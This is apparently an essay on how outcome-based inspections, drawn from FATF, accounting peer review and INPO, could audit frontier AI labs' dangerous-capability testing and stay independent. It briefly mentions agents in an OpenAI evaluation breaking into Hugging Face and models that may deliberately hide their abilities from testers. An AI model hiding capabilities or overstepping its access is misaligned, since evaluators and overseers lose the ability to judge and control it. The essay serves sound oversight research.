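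The timing of risk assessments is more direct evidence of box-ticking. Each country is supposed to work out where its laundering risks lie and set its policies accordingly. Nearly two-thirds of the countries in FATF's sample finished this work in the year before the inspectors arrived, and a third of those finished in the last six months. For more than half the sample, it was their first such assessment. When the inspectors arrived, many governments had not had time to act on the results. The timing probably reflects box-ticking, but the approaching inspection probably also made countries do work they would otherwise have put off.

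Businesses also treat compliance as a formality. Banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the country's main risks in 72% of the sampled countries, but lawyers and notaries did so in 6%.

More than 80% of FATF members did well at understanding risk and at cooperating with other countries, which officials can largely achieve by themselves. Only 17% did well at supervision and 16% at company ownership, which both require people outside government to behave differently. The same is true of getting businesses to take precautions, for which 97% of all 120 jurisdictions received a low or moderate grade. Even the good grades may be too high. FATF noticed that countries' high marks for cooperation didn't fit their small number of cross-border investigations, and suggested that the cooperation was not leading to successful cases. If so, a grade meant to measure results was rewarding activity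 instead.

In the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), the ministers of FATF's member countries acknowledged that measures were not yet effective in all countries and also promised to fix the significant gaps in their own laws.

### What changed in the fifth round

FATF began its fifth round in 2024 and plans to complete it in six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. A shorter cycle makes last-minute preparation less rewarding because the next visit comes sooner.

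Malaysia was one of the first countries evaluated in this round. RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review*, a trade-press summary that draws on the ratings firm Moody's, reports notable improvements, including in the technical grades. This is thin evidence. Better grades in this round would need careful interpretation anyway, because FATF has changed two of the outcomes.

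In the previous round, Outcome 3 covered the supervision of all regulated businesses and Outcome 4 covered the precautions those businesses took. Outcome 3 now covers both supervision and precautions for financial firms and cryptocurrency businesses. Outcome 4 does the same for lawyers, estate agents, casinos and similar trades, which have generally been much weaker. A country with good banks and careless estate agents might have received "moderate" for both outcomes in the previous round, and could now receive "substantial" and "low" without having changed anything. The new grades are more informative, but comparing them with the old ones could suggest progress or decline that never happened.

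FATF has also tightened the advice that assessors give. They should normally set no more than two or three key actions for each outcome, each measurable and with a deadline. A country then has to report on, say, how quickly its police can identify a company's owner, which it can't do just by sending FATF a new statute.

### Grading results without good data

Halliday, Levi and Reuter welcomed the move to grading results but doubted that FATF could do it well. They wrote that most countries lacked the systematic data needed for a defensible judgement and were unlikely to have it in the foreseeable future. They also pointed out that FATF had never shown that following its Recommendations reduces laundering, and had instead relied on the idea being plausible.

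*Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, a later paper by the same three researchers, argues that there are no credible estimates of how much money is laundered, either worldwide or in individual countries, so a reduction in laundering can't serve as a measure of success. It also finds that evaluators have made little effort to collect qualitative evidence or to analyse seriously the data they do have.

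An assessor who sees only the number of convictions can't tell how effective a country's police are, because that number also depends on how much crime there is. Suppose one country convicts 100 of its 10,000 launderers in a year and another convicts 10 of its 50. The first has ten times as many convictions, but it catches 1% of its launderers, while the second catches 20%.

FATF does not seem to have answered these critics directly, but in its methodology it tells assessors that grading effectiveness "is not a statistical exercise". They should combine figures with case studies and interviews, read the figures in light of the country's circumstances, and be particularly cautious about comparing countries. FATF also warns that a lot of activity does not always produce the desired outcome. The burden of proof stays with the country.

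This is a reasonable answer for some outcomes. An assessor can learn a lot about company ownership by picking twenty companies and timing how long the police take to identify the owners, without knowing how much money is laundered worldwide. The answer is weak for other outcomes, such as recovering criminal proceeds. FATF claimed in a 2022 report that countries recover only a very small fraction of these proceeds, but that claim requires an estimate of total proceeds, the kind of figure that the critics consider unreliable. The fraction is probably small on any plausible estimate, but an assessor couldn't use it to tell a good country from a mediocre one.

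Designers of a new scheme should choose outcomes that inspectors can check against a known answer where possible, and admit where they can't. Whether the FATF system as a whole has reduced laundering is a separate, harder question.

### What safety frameworks leave open

The safety frameworks that AI developers publish would mostly help inspectors with the legal half of such a rating. Inspectors could grade the twelve frameworks METR compared against common criteria without visiting a lab. METR's counts imply that at least three of the twelve companies would fail a requirement to set capability thresholds, four a requirement to set conditions for stopping development, and five a requirement to have a way of drawing out a model's full abilities.

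No common criteria exist yet, so a company can easily keep its commitments by promising little. California's law could encourage vaguer frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break. A standard would need to set minimum thresholds itself, as FATF does with its Recommendations.

Common criteria would still only show what the companies have promised. A results test would ask quite different questions about the same subjects:

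| A typical commitment | What a results test would ask |
|---|---|
| Test new models for dangerous abilities | Have outsiders later found abilities that the company's tests missed? |
| Draw out the model's full ability during tests | How much more could a skilled outside team get from the same model? |
| Add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold | Did the safeguards work from the first day anyone used the model? |
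| Pause if the safeguards are not ready | Has the company ever delayed a model for this reason, and who decided? |

There are two good reasons to include such questions from the start. First, FATF spent more than 20 years on rules before it graded results, and then found that three-quarters of countries passed on laws and a fifth on results. Second, AI tests change quickly, which is also why Wagman wants criteria based on outcomes. A rule that names a particular test will become outdated, while a requirement to find dangerous abilities in time should still make sense when the tests have changed.

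But results grades leave more to the inspector's judgement. A company can check for itself whether it deserves a technical grade. A results grade leaves room for favours and grudges, and a company that dislikes its grade can always blame the inspector. The technical half is worth keeping because it takes few resources, is hard to dispute, and gives inspectors a list of promises to follow up.

### A draft AI outcome

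An AI standard would need several outcomes, covering matters such as the security of models against theft and the reporting of incidents. One of the most important could read, in FATF's style: *Developers find a model's dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it, inside the company or outside, and act on what they find.*

"Before anyone uses it" is better than "before release", because a model can do harm long before then, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The agents responsible were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so the outcome would also have to cover the tests. Developers would have to run the early tests in a secure environment and watch the model closely.

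FATF opens every outcome with a short description of success, and the one for this outcome could read as follows. The developer knows which abilities to look for and tests for them early enough to change its plans. Its testers try at least as hard as a capable attacker would. Nobody uses a model that has passed a threshold until the matching safeguards work. The national supervisor checks the results independently, and over time outsiders rarely discover a serious ability that the developer had missed.

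"Dangerous capability" would need a shared definition. Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction could be a starting point, along with thresholds for cyberattacks and for evading human control. The core issues and evidence could look like this:

| Core issue | Evidence an inspector would ask for |
|---|---|
| How well does the developer predict which dangerous abilities its next model may have? | Forecasts written before training, compared with what tests later found |
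| How early and how often does it test? | Dated test records, set against the dates of first internal use, major updates and release |
| How hard do its testers try to draw out a model's abilities? | Staff time and computing power spent, tools the model had, and results with its refusals removed |
| How often do the tests miss something? | Discoveries by users and outside researchers, repeat tests by another team |
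| What does the developer do when it finds something? | Minutes of release decisions, delays, and tests of the safeguards it added |
| How well does the national supervisor check all this? | Its own test results, the problems it found that the company had missed, and what changed afterwards |

Removing refusals matters because most commercial models decline dangerous requests. Testers who record only the refusals learn how the model responds to plain requests, but not what it can do. Tests of an open-weight model should include retraining, because attackers who download it will try that too.

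The last core issue is based on FATF's new Outcome 3, in which assessors grade the supervisor and the firms together. Inspectors who visit a lab directly could leave it out. Foreign governments reviewing a national supervisor would put most of their effort into this issue, and could ask for summaries of the other evidence.

Suppose a lab's framework requires a biology test before release. The lab tests a model on 1 March, finds it just below the threshold, begins using it internally on 10 March and releases it on 1 May. In June, university researchers give the model better instructions and access to a database, and it easily crosses the threshold. The lab would get full marks for compliance because it kept every promise in its framework. It would do badly on results, though, because it missed a dangerous ability that outsiders found within weeks using ordinary methods.

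The four grades could be defined this way:

| Grade | What inspectors find |
|---|---|
| High | The developer tests every model before its first internal use and after major changes. Independent teams with equal access find nothing serious that it missed, and it has acted promptly on its own findings. |
| Substantial | Testing covers every shared threshold before internal use. The developer has missed some abilities, but discovered them itself and fixed the problem before harm occurred. |
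| Moderate | The developer tests before release but not reliably before internal use, or outsiders with modest resources can get clearly more out of its models than its testers did. |
| Low | The developer can't produce dated records, or has used or released a model despite knowing that it had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. |

The lab in the example would get "moderate". Its inspectors might disagree about the rating if the researchers' method was truly new. FATF has assessors explain how much weight they gave each core issue, and doing the same here would help readers follow the argument.

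Two rules would make it harder for a company to improve its result through last-minute preparation. Inspectors, rather than the company, should choose which models to examine. They should also review at least the previous two years, since a company can write an excellent testing procedure a month before the visit but can't go back and run the tests. This would penalise young companies, so they could receive a provisional grade.

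### What inspectors could measure in 2026

Labs already hold much of this evidence. They have records of when they trained a model, when staff began using it and when testers ran each test, so an inspector with access to those records could grade the timing fairly confidently. The same is true of staff time, computing power and release decisions.

Inspectors could also measure the quality of a company's tests by repeating some of them. If an outside team with the same access gets 60% on a hacking test where the company reported 30%, the company did not try hard enough or tried the wrong things. The government AI institutes have already practised testing the same models and comparing methods, so this needs no new science. But the testers would need access to versions of the model that don't refuse requests, which companies have good reason to guard closely.

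Dangerous abilities that everyone missed are harder to count, for the same reason that launderers are. If nobody reports a dangerous ability after release, the tests may have been good, the model may be harmless, or nobody may have looked. But AI inspectors have options that FATF's assessors lack.

One is a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams separately search for ways to make a model give dangerous help. The first finds 8, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 8, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses. Since it found 6, the total is probably about 12. Together the teams have found 10, so about 2 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. Teams with similar training tend to find and overlook the same weaknesses, which makes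 the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum.

An inspector could also have someone train a model to have an unusual but harmless skill that appears only under certain conditions, then ask the company's testers to find it. If they find only two of ten planted skills, their clean results on other models deserve little trust. Finding nine would justify more trust, although real dangerous abilities may be harder to spot than planted ones. Nobody can run an equivalent test for money laundering on a national scale.

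Auditors in 2026 would still be unable to measure some things, most importantly how much a model would help an attacker. Researchers can compare volunteers who have a model with volunteers who don't, but they can't have either group build a real weapon, so they must use safer tasks and guess at the rest. Tests for models that might deliberately hide their abilities are also immature, so a search like the one Apollo Research is running at OpenAI can't yet rule out such behaviour, even if it finds nothing. Nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened, either.

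FATF's rule on missing evidence needs to change for AI audits. Its assessors treat a system as ineffective whenever the country can't show otherwise, which is sensible when the country could have kept records. Applied strictly to AI, the rule would give every developer the same low grade on hidden abilities, so none would have a reason to improve. Inspectors should give a low grade when a company withholds evidence or never collected evidence that it could have. Where the science to measure something doesn't exist, they should write "not yet measurable" and leave that question out of the grade until it does.

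## Choosing inspectors who will report what they find

Grading results leaves more to the inspector's judgement than a checklist does, so the choice of inspector matters more. An inspector who could lose a client, a job or a colleague's goodwill by writing a critical report has a reason to write a milder one. FATF relies on officials from other member countries. American accounting firms reviewed each other in a similar way until 2002, when the system collapsed in a scandal. Nuclear power companies still review each other, with much better results.

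### How FATF staffs an evaluation

FATF (2022) adopted the procedures for its current round of evaluations and last amended them in June 2026. Under the October 2024 version (FATF, 2024), a team has five or six assessors, mostly from FATF's member countries, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Staff from FATF's secretariat support them. Governments volunteer the candidates, and FATF's President normally confirms the team at least seven months before the visit.

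Assessors must first complete a training course, and FATF considers how well they did in it when choosing them. It also considers their experience, language skills and tact, whether they know the country's type of legal system, and whether the head of their delegation has promised them enough time for the long process.

Generally, three independent reviewers check the draft for quality and consistency with earlier reports. Two come from FATF and one from another assessment body, such as a regional body or the IMF. The reviewers can't come from the assessors' countries, so a country under evaluation deals with experts from several governments.

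Before seeing confidential documents, assessors and reviewers sign an agreement to disclose possible bias and conflicts of interest. This should expose an assessor who owns shares in one of the assessed country's banks. But most assessors work for governments that the assessed country may one day help to inspect, and the agreement does little about that conflict.

Qualified people are also scarce. FATF Platform's *Meeting Summary* of a 2017 meeting records that FATF needed almost 250 assessors to meet its target. Each member's evaluation uses five or six assessors and two FATF reviewers, so an equal share of the work would be seven or eight people per member over the six-year round, plus more for follow-up. FATF uses a formula to set each member's minimum contribution and tells the plenary at least once a year which members are behind. A member that is still short when the round ends in June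 2031 will pay a charge equal to the value of the people it failed to provide. In serious cases the plenary can suspend the member.

The charge is a sensible backstop, but it comes late, and a rich country might prefer to pay it instead of sending an assessor. FATF would then have the money but still lack a prosecutor who speaks the right language. The shortage would be worse for AI labs, because the people best qualified to inspect a frontier developer are the ones its rivals least want to spare.

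### Why inspectors who take turns may go easy on each other

FATF deliberately keeps its evaluations mutual, for good reasons. Officials who will face the same inspection have a reason to be fair, and they learn from seeing how other countries work. But they also have a reason to be lenient, because an official who criticises another country's police this year may find that country's prosecutor on the team that inspects their own country a few years later.

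FATF limits leniency by mixing nationalities on its teams. It also lets experts from countries that its review group (ICRG) is monitoring join the group's regional discussions only when their own country's report is on the agenda, so two countries in trouble can't easily support each other. It is hard to tell how much leniency remains. Halliday and colleagues found similar ratings for corrupt and clean countries, which could reflect leniency or just a standard that looked mainly at laws.

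A small model helps show when an inspector would rather keep quiet. Suppose lab A inspects lab B and finds a serious problem. If A reports it, A gains *g*, perhaps because its reputation improves or because an accident that would hurt every lab becomes less likely. B may retaliate when it inspects A by exaggerating whatever it finds, in which case A loses *r*. The retaliation comes later, so A multiplies this loss by a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1.

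If the two labs swap inspections, A reports the problem only if *g* is greater than *d* × *r*. For example, if *g* is 1, *r* is 3 and *d* is 0.9, A would gain 1 and lose 2.7 by reporting, so A keeps quiet.

Now suppose there are *n* labs, and a random draw each year decides who inspects whom. The chance that B is A's next inspector is 1/(*n* − 1), so A reports if *g* is greater than *d* × *r*/(*n* − 1). With five labs, the expected loss falls to 2.7/4, or 0.675, and A reports. Four labs would also be enough, with an expected loss of 0.9, but three would not.

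This result assumes that only B would retaliate. If all the other labs would punish any lab that reports problems, A's next inspector will retaliate whoever it is, and the cost returns to 2.7. If only two of the other four labs would retaliate, the cost is 1.35, which is still too high.

The result also assumes that B gives up if it doesn't draw A in the first year. If B instead waits until it draws A, with a one-in-four chance each year until it does, A's expected loss after discounting is about 2.08, and A keeps quiet. The group would then need at least 20 members for A to do better by reporting honestly.

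| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Does A report, for a gain of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs swap inspections | 2.7 | No |
| Random draw among five, B retaliates next year or never | 0.675 | Yes |
| Random draw among five, two labs retaliate | 1.35 | No |
| Random draw among five, all retaliate together | 2.7 | No |
| Random draw among five, B waits for its turn | 2.08 | No |
| Random draw among 40, B waits for its turn | 0.56 | Yes |

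The numbers are invented, and FATF sends teams every few years rather than one inspector every year. Still, its 40 members give it an advantage over a club of five labs, where any two labs soon meet again. But FATF prefers assessors who share a country's language and legal tradition, which reduces this advantage because the assessors may keep coming from the same few neighbours.

A scheme can also change *g* and *r* directly. It could penalise inspectors who miss a problem that somebody else later finds, which makes reporting more attractive. It could also have a neutral body check every finding against the evidence, which makes retaliation harder. Labs would need the neutral check anyway, because competitors can also report too much. If a bad report would delay B's next model, A gains from reporting even a trivial problem.

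### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Companies with publicly traded shares must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts. From 1977 the profession's own association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), required firms that did this work to let another firm review them. According to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, the agency that investigates for Congress, reviewers judged a firm's system of quality control, a committee of accountants oversaw the reviews, and a Public Oversight Board with five public members oversaw the committee. Each firm had a review every three years, and the results went into a public file, according to the board's last annual report (Public Oversight Board, 2002).

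Arthur Andersen, one of the "Big Five" accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting it had overstated its earnings. A month later, Andersen announced that its rival Deloitte & Touche had given it a clean review. Deloitte had looked at 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*.

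Because of Enron, Deloitte added checks to its review of Andersen, and the oversight board sent three or four of its own staff to watch. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's documentation and its communication with the committees that oversee audits at client companies. Deloitte still passed the firm. By the end of August 2002, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

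Deloitte doesn't deserve all the blame for missing the trouble at Andersen. Andersen collapsed after a criminal prosecution over shredded documents, and a review of audit files was unlikely to predict that. A firm can also have decent procedures and still fail badly with one client.

Deloitte had also carried out Andersen's previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems. Critics pointed out that in about 25 years no Big Five firm had given another a qualified report, one that expresses reservations. SEC staff had examined the Big Five's peer reviews and concluded that they often contained major mistakes, which the final assessments often ignored. According to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the staff report "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became the SEC's chairman in August 2001. Pitt had earlier worked as a lawyer for all five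 firms, though there was no specific evidence that he cancelled the report.

In the model's terms, the arrangement gave reviewers little to gain from a harsh report and a lot to lose. There were only five firms of this size, and Deloitte reviewed Andersen twice in a row. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the oversight board as their client, but the AICPA refused, so the reviewed firm remained the client. The profession also funded the board and capped its budget at $5.2 million. According to GAO, nobody in the system could subpoena records or witnesses. The system could only expel a firm or impose penalties that members had already agreed to accept.

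The oversight board decided to disband in January 2002, days after the SEC proposed a successor without consulting it. In July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators* recounts. The PCAOB employs its own inspectors, visits the largest firms every year, and must publish the results.

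PCAOB inspectors report many more problems than the peer reviewers did. In the 2022 and 2023 inspections, they found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026). A deficiency here means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, so the company's accounts may still have been correct. The comparison is also imperfect because the peer reviewers judged whole firms rather than individual audits. But unless audits were far better in the 1990s, it is hard to believe that 25 years of clean reports were accurate.

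Public inspectors can come under pressure as well. Since 2025 the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. In the same period, the four firms' deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, and Ernst & Young's fell from 28% to 5%. According to the blog post, the odds that chance produced the overall fall are 1 in 14,000.

The firms may have improved, as they had the year before, but the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14% and 17%. The PCAOB published a study of the previous, smaller improvement but not of this one. The post's author suspects that the regulator has become more lenient, perhaps by dropping findings after its staff had drafted them, but admits that this is speculation, and the evidence falls well short of proof. Even so, although PCAOB inspectors don't have to fear that Deloitte will inspect them in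 return, the board that signs their reports depends on the SEC for its seats and its money.

### Why nuclear operators report each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. That December, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in detail.

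An INPO team has about 20 members. A third are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then writes its report and reviews it with INPO's president. INPO inspects each site every two years.

INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets the chief executives of all the nuclear utilities (26 at the time) in a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. About 40% of sites receive a 1, a grade one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

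INPO has been willing to use its influence. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response and kept sending inspectors and letters. Its concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to shut the plant down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO later condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

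Nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable since INPO started. Workers' collective radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The commission gives INPO part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much INPO deserves because the regulator and the insurers were inspecting the same plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

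INPO pays its inspectors industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. The same was true of Deloitte's accountants. The main difference is in the conditions the two groups worked under.

A nuclear company suffers when another company's plant has an accident. After Three Mile Island, the whole industry lost the public's trust, and utilities cancelled many planned reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as Reddy explains in a blog post on insurance for AI, every operator must also contribute money after a major accident at anyone's plant. So an operator that helps hide a neighbour's problem is also hiding a risk to itself. This shared risk raises *g* in the model.

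Insurance adds to the pressure on the plant under inspection. The operators insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own together. The insurer can look at INPO's grades and charges less for plants with good ones. INPO has no legal power to make anyone join, but the insurer expects its customers to belong, and the Deepwater commission thought the insurer would quickly consider cancelling the cover of any that left.

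A regulator that can close a plant, the NRC, stands behind both. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at specific plants, so a company can't safely ignore INPO's findings. The commission contrasts this with two cases in which an industry largely policed itself. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and four years later its chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". American power companies avoided regulation of toxic coal ash by promising to manage it themselves. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

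INPO also keeps its grades secret from the public, and it removes the plant's name when it shares a lesson with other companies. A manager can therefore admit a problem without it appearing in the newspaper, and a company with a bad grade has less reason to retaliate. In accounting, review results went into a public file, and reviewers wrote almost nothing useful. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether INPO is strict enough. Secrecy seems acceptable for nuclear plants mainly because the regulator does its own inspections and hears about the worst problems.

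The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, runs similar reviews across borders. Its members answer to many different regulators, and no single insurer covers them all. The Japanese company that owned the Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami caused meltdowns there in 2011. WANO's reviews then dealt mostly with how well staff ran a plant, and much less with whether its design could withstand a large wave. One accident can't show how many others the reviews prevented, but inspectors who report honestly can still miss a danger outside the scope of their review.

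INPO's position has become less secure. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair calling INPO's reviews "way more intrusive" than the regulator's own. The NRC has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. New reactor companies, however, have been slow to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined its scheme for reactor suppliers. Some others said they might join later, and most have yet to build anything. If the regulator relies more on INPO while newcomers stay outside it, some of the least experienced operators could end up with the fewest inspections.

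### What AI labs could copy from the nuclear industry

*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), a presentation by a former head of INPO, discusses why other industries can't replicate the nuclear industry's self-regulation. A single accident frightened all the American utilities. They served different regions, so they competed less. They also used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other.

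Very little of this applies to frontier developers, which compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A disaster at one lab might bring strict laws down on all of them, which would give them a shared interest in preventing one, as the utilities have. A smaller failure would probably just send that lab's customers to its competitors, which would then have no reason to prevent it.

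The Deepwater commission found similar obstacles in the oil industry, where companies feared that inspectors would reveal confidential technology to competitors. Oil executives also wanted assurance that nobody would use their cooperation on safety as evidence of an antitrust violation. Labs would need the same assurance before they discussed each other's release decisions privately. The commission insisted that the oil industry's main lobbying group stay out of inspections, since its record of opposing safety rules would destroy the inspections' credibility.

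Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They studied industry groups in aviation and nuclear power and argue that voluntary bodies can do useful safety work by drawing on the labs' expertise. Some of their recommendations are for the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies. But sharing expertise is easier than grading a competitor, and the nuclear industry's peer grading had the backing of a regulator and an insurer.

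Governments could provide some of that support. The commission suggested making membership of a safety institute a condition for drilling in federal waters. A government could likewise buy AI services only from labs that accept inspection. Insurers could adjust premiums according to an inspector's findings, but this would matter only if labs bought enough insurance for the premiums to be a significant expense.

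### Paid reviewers and internal auditors

An outside firm that reviews a lab is never inspected by that lab, so it has no favour to return. It may still be tempted to go easy on the lab to keep its fee. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm that could check whether a lab follows its own safety framework, but doesn't cover whether the framework is good enough.

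| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
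| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements from May 2025, and one of the researchers worked at METR. No type of firm rates well on everything, so the paper's more ambitious option pairs a Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm. The accountants would know how to run a review, and the evaluators would know what a frontier lab's safeguards should look like. But each firm could blame the other if the review missed something.

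The five criteria omit independence, which may matter more than any of them. Homewood and colleagues discuss the lack of it separately, as a source of false results. Reviewers want to keep large clients, particularly where there are few of them, and a small firm depends on each client more than a large one does. An evaluator with four labs as equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one of them left. A global accounting firm would hardly notice the loss of the review fee, but it might also sell the lab tax advice or consulting worth far more. Reputation gives reviewers a reason to be strict, since companies tend to choose well-known auditors and a reviewer caught approving a bad lab would lose business. But Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to protect, and it still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

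The paper advises labs to choose a reviewer that sells them nothing else. This would be hard to do with Anthropic's partner Accenture, which is a consulting firm. Nonprofit evaluators that take no fees from labs avoid the problem, but they still need the labs' permission to enter.

Changing who reviewers work for would do more to get their findings reported than choosing them carefully. Labs could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the reviewers, decide how long they stay and receive their reports. This is close to what the accounting panel proposed in 2000. Under the White House plan, each company would instead hire its own auditor.

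Internal auditors work for the lab. In most large companies they examine how well the organisation controls its risks, and they report directly to the board so that the managers they criticise can't easily silence them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose the same for frontier developers. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. An inspector who visits every two years would miss most of these releases, while an internal auditor is always there and can, in principle, see everything.

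Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. Audits of a model, such as checks on whether its dangerous-capability tests are valid, give the most direct evidence but go out of date quickly and need scarce experts. Audits of the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid longer. Audits of who can approve or stop a release are cheapest and stay valid longest. The last two kinds need less specialised AI knowledge, so ordinary auditors could start on them soon.

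Internal auditors depend on the lab for their salaries and careers. Reporting to the board helps only if the board is willing to overrule the chief executive, which is less certain at a company whose founder still runs it. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour a mixed team, with a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. The specialists would add some independence, but the company would still hire them, and the public might never see what they found. Internal audit is best treated as something for outside inspectors to examine. For example, the inspectors would learn a lot from finding that the auditors warned the board about a weak safeguard in March and the lab released the model in April anyway.

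Rival labs could still contribute inspectors, as nuclear companies do. On an INPO-style team, permanent staff would lead the inspection and a neutral body would decide the grade, so a visiting engineer from another lab could not hide or invent a finding alone. Retaliation would be much harder than if two labs inspected each other directly. The engineer would still return to a competitor with knowledge that the inspected lab's owners would rather keep private.

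## Getting access to the evidence

Even an honest, expert inspector can write a useless report if the people under inspection decide what to show. FATF makes the country under review prove its case, so missing evidence counts against it. AI labs have not accepted such a rule, and they negotiate with each evaluator over what it may see, whom it may talk to and what it may publish.

### How FATF gets evidence from a country

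Under FATF's October 2024 procedures, the country being assessed has to supply all the relevant information. If it misses the deadlines, FATF's President may write to the responsible minister, and FATF may postpone the report and publicise the delay. If postponement isn't practical, the assessors finish the report with the information they have. A police force that hides how few laundering cases it opened is therefore still likely to get a poor grade.

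FATF's plenary decides the order of evaluations, mainly by how long ago each country was last evaluated. The gap should ideally be between 5 and 11 years. A country's account of its laws is due about 15 months before the plenary debates the report, and assessors apply the version of the standard in force on that date. The country must supply its laws and guidelines in the original and in the language of the evaluation. It also answers a questionnaire about its risks and about the size and structure of its banks, cryptocurrency firms and other regulated businesses. FATF's staff should be in touch with the country from at least eight months before the visit.

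Before they travel, the assessors decide how much attention each risk deserves, which FATF calls scoping. In a country with large casinos and hardly any insurers, they might arrange several meetings about casinos and none about insurance. Reviewers from outside the team comment on these choices. Without scoping, five or six people couldn't cover a whole country in about two weeks. But much of the information comes from the government, which may play down its worst sector. If the assessors believe a government that plays down real estate, for example, they may never meet the estate agents who sell houses for cash.

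For the visit, the country provides an office, internet access and professional interpreters. It must also guard against listening and recording devices in the team's meetings with officials and its private discussions. This is a little awkward because the host government is one of the more likely eavesdroppers. Assessors can ask for documents and data, but the country may redact documents where necessary.

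The agreement that assessors and reviewers sign also requires them to keep the material they receive confidential. They may use it only for the evaluation, and they can't release it unless both FATF and the assessed country consent. The police therefore have less to fear from showing a foreign prosecutor how they handled a delicate case. But readers of the published report have to trust the assessors' account of evidence they can't see themselves.

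### What a country can arrange before the visit

FATF expects countries to prepare for the evaluation, and each country pays to train its own officials. In 15 months a government can pass a law, fill vacancies and write a national strategy. It can also rehearse its officials' answers and pick out its best cases.

It is hard for an assessor to judge a country's police from cases the country has picked. Suppose the police carried out 400 laundering investigations and handled 30% of them well. They could present 12 excellent files, and an assessor who read only those would learn nothing about the 280 bad investigations. If the assessor asked for a list of all 400 and drew 12 at random, about three or four would be good. The chance that all 12 would be good is 0.3 to the power of 12, or about one in two million. A country that refused to hand over the list would have failed to show that its police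 investigate laundering well.

The same method would work on a lab's test records, release decisions or staff complaints, provided the inspector gets the full list. Surprise visits would also make preparation harder, but FATF could hardly use them because its teams need interpreters, translated laws and meetings with a dozen agencies. An assessor who works inside a lab for months has less need for surprise. If the assessor can open records without asking, the lab won't know which one the assessor will open next.

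### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to peer inspection. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The testers used the same interface as paying customers, but each company relaxed some of the usual filters around its models so that the testers could see how the models themselves responded.

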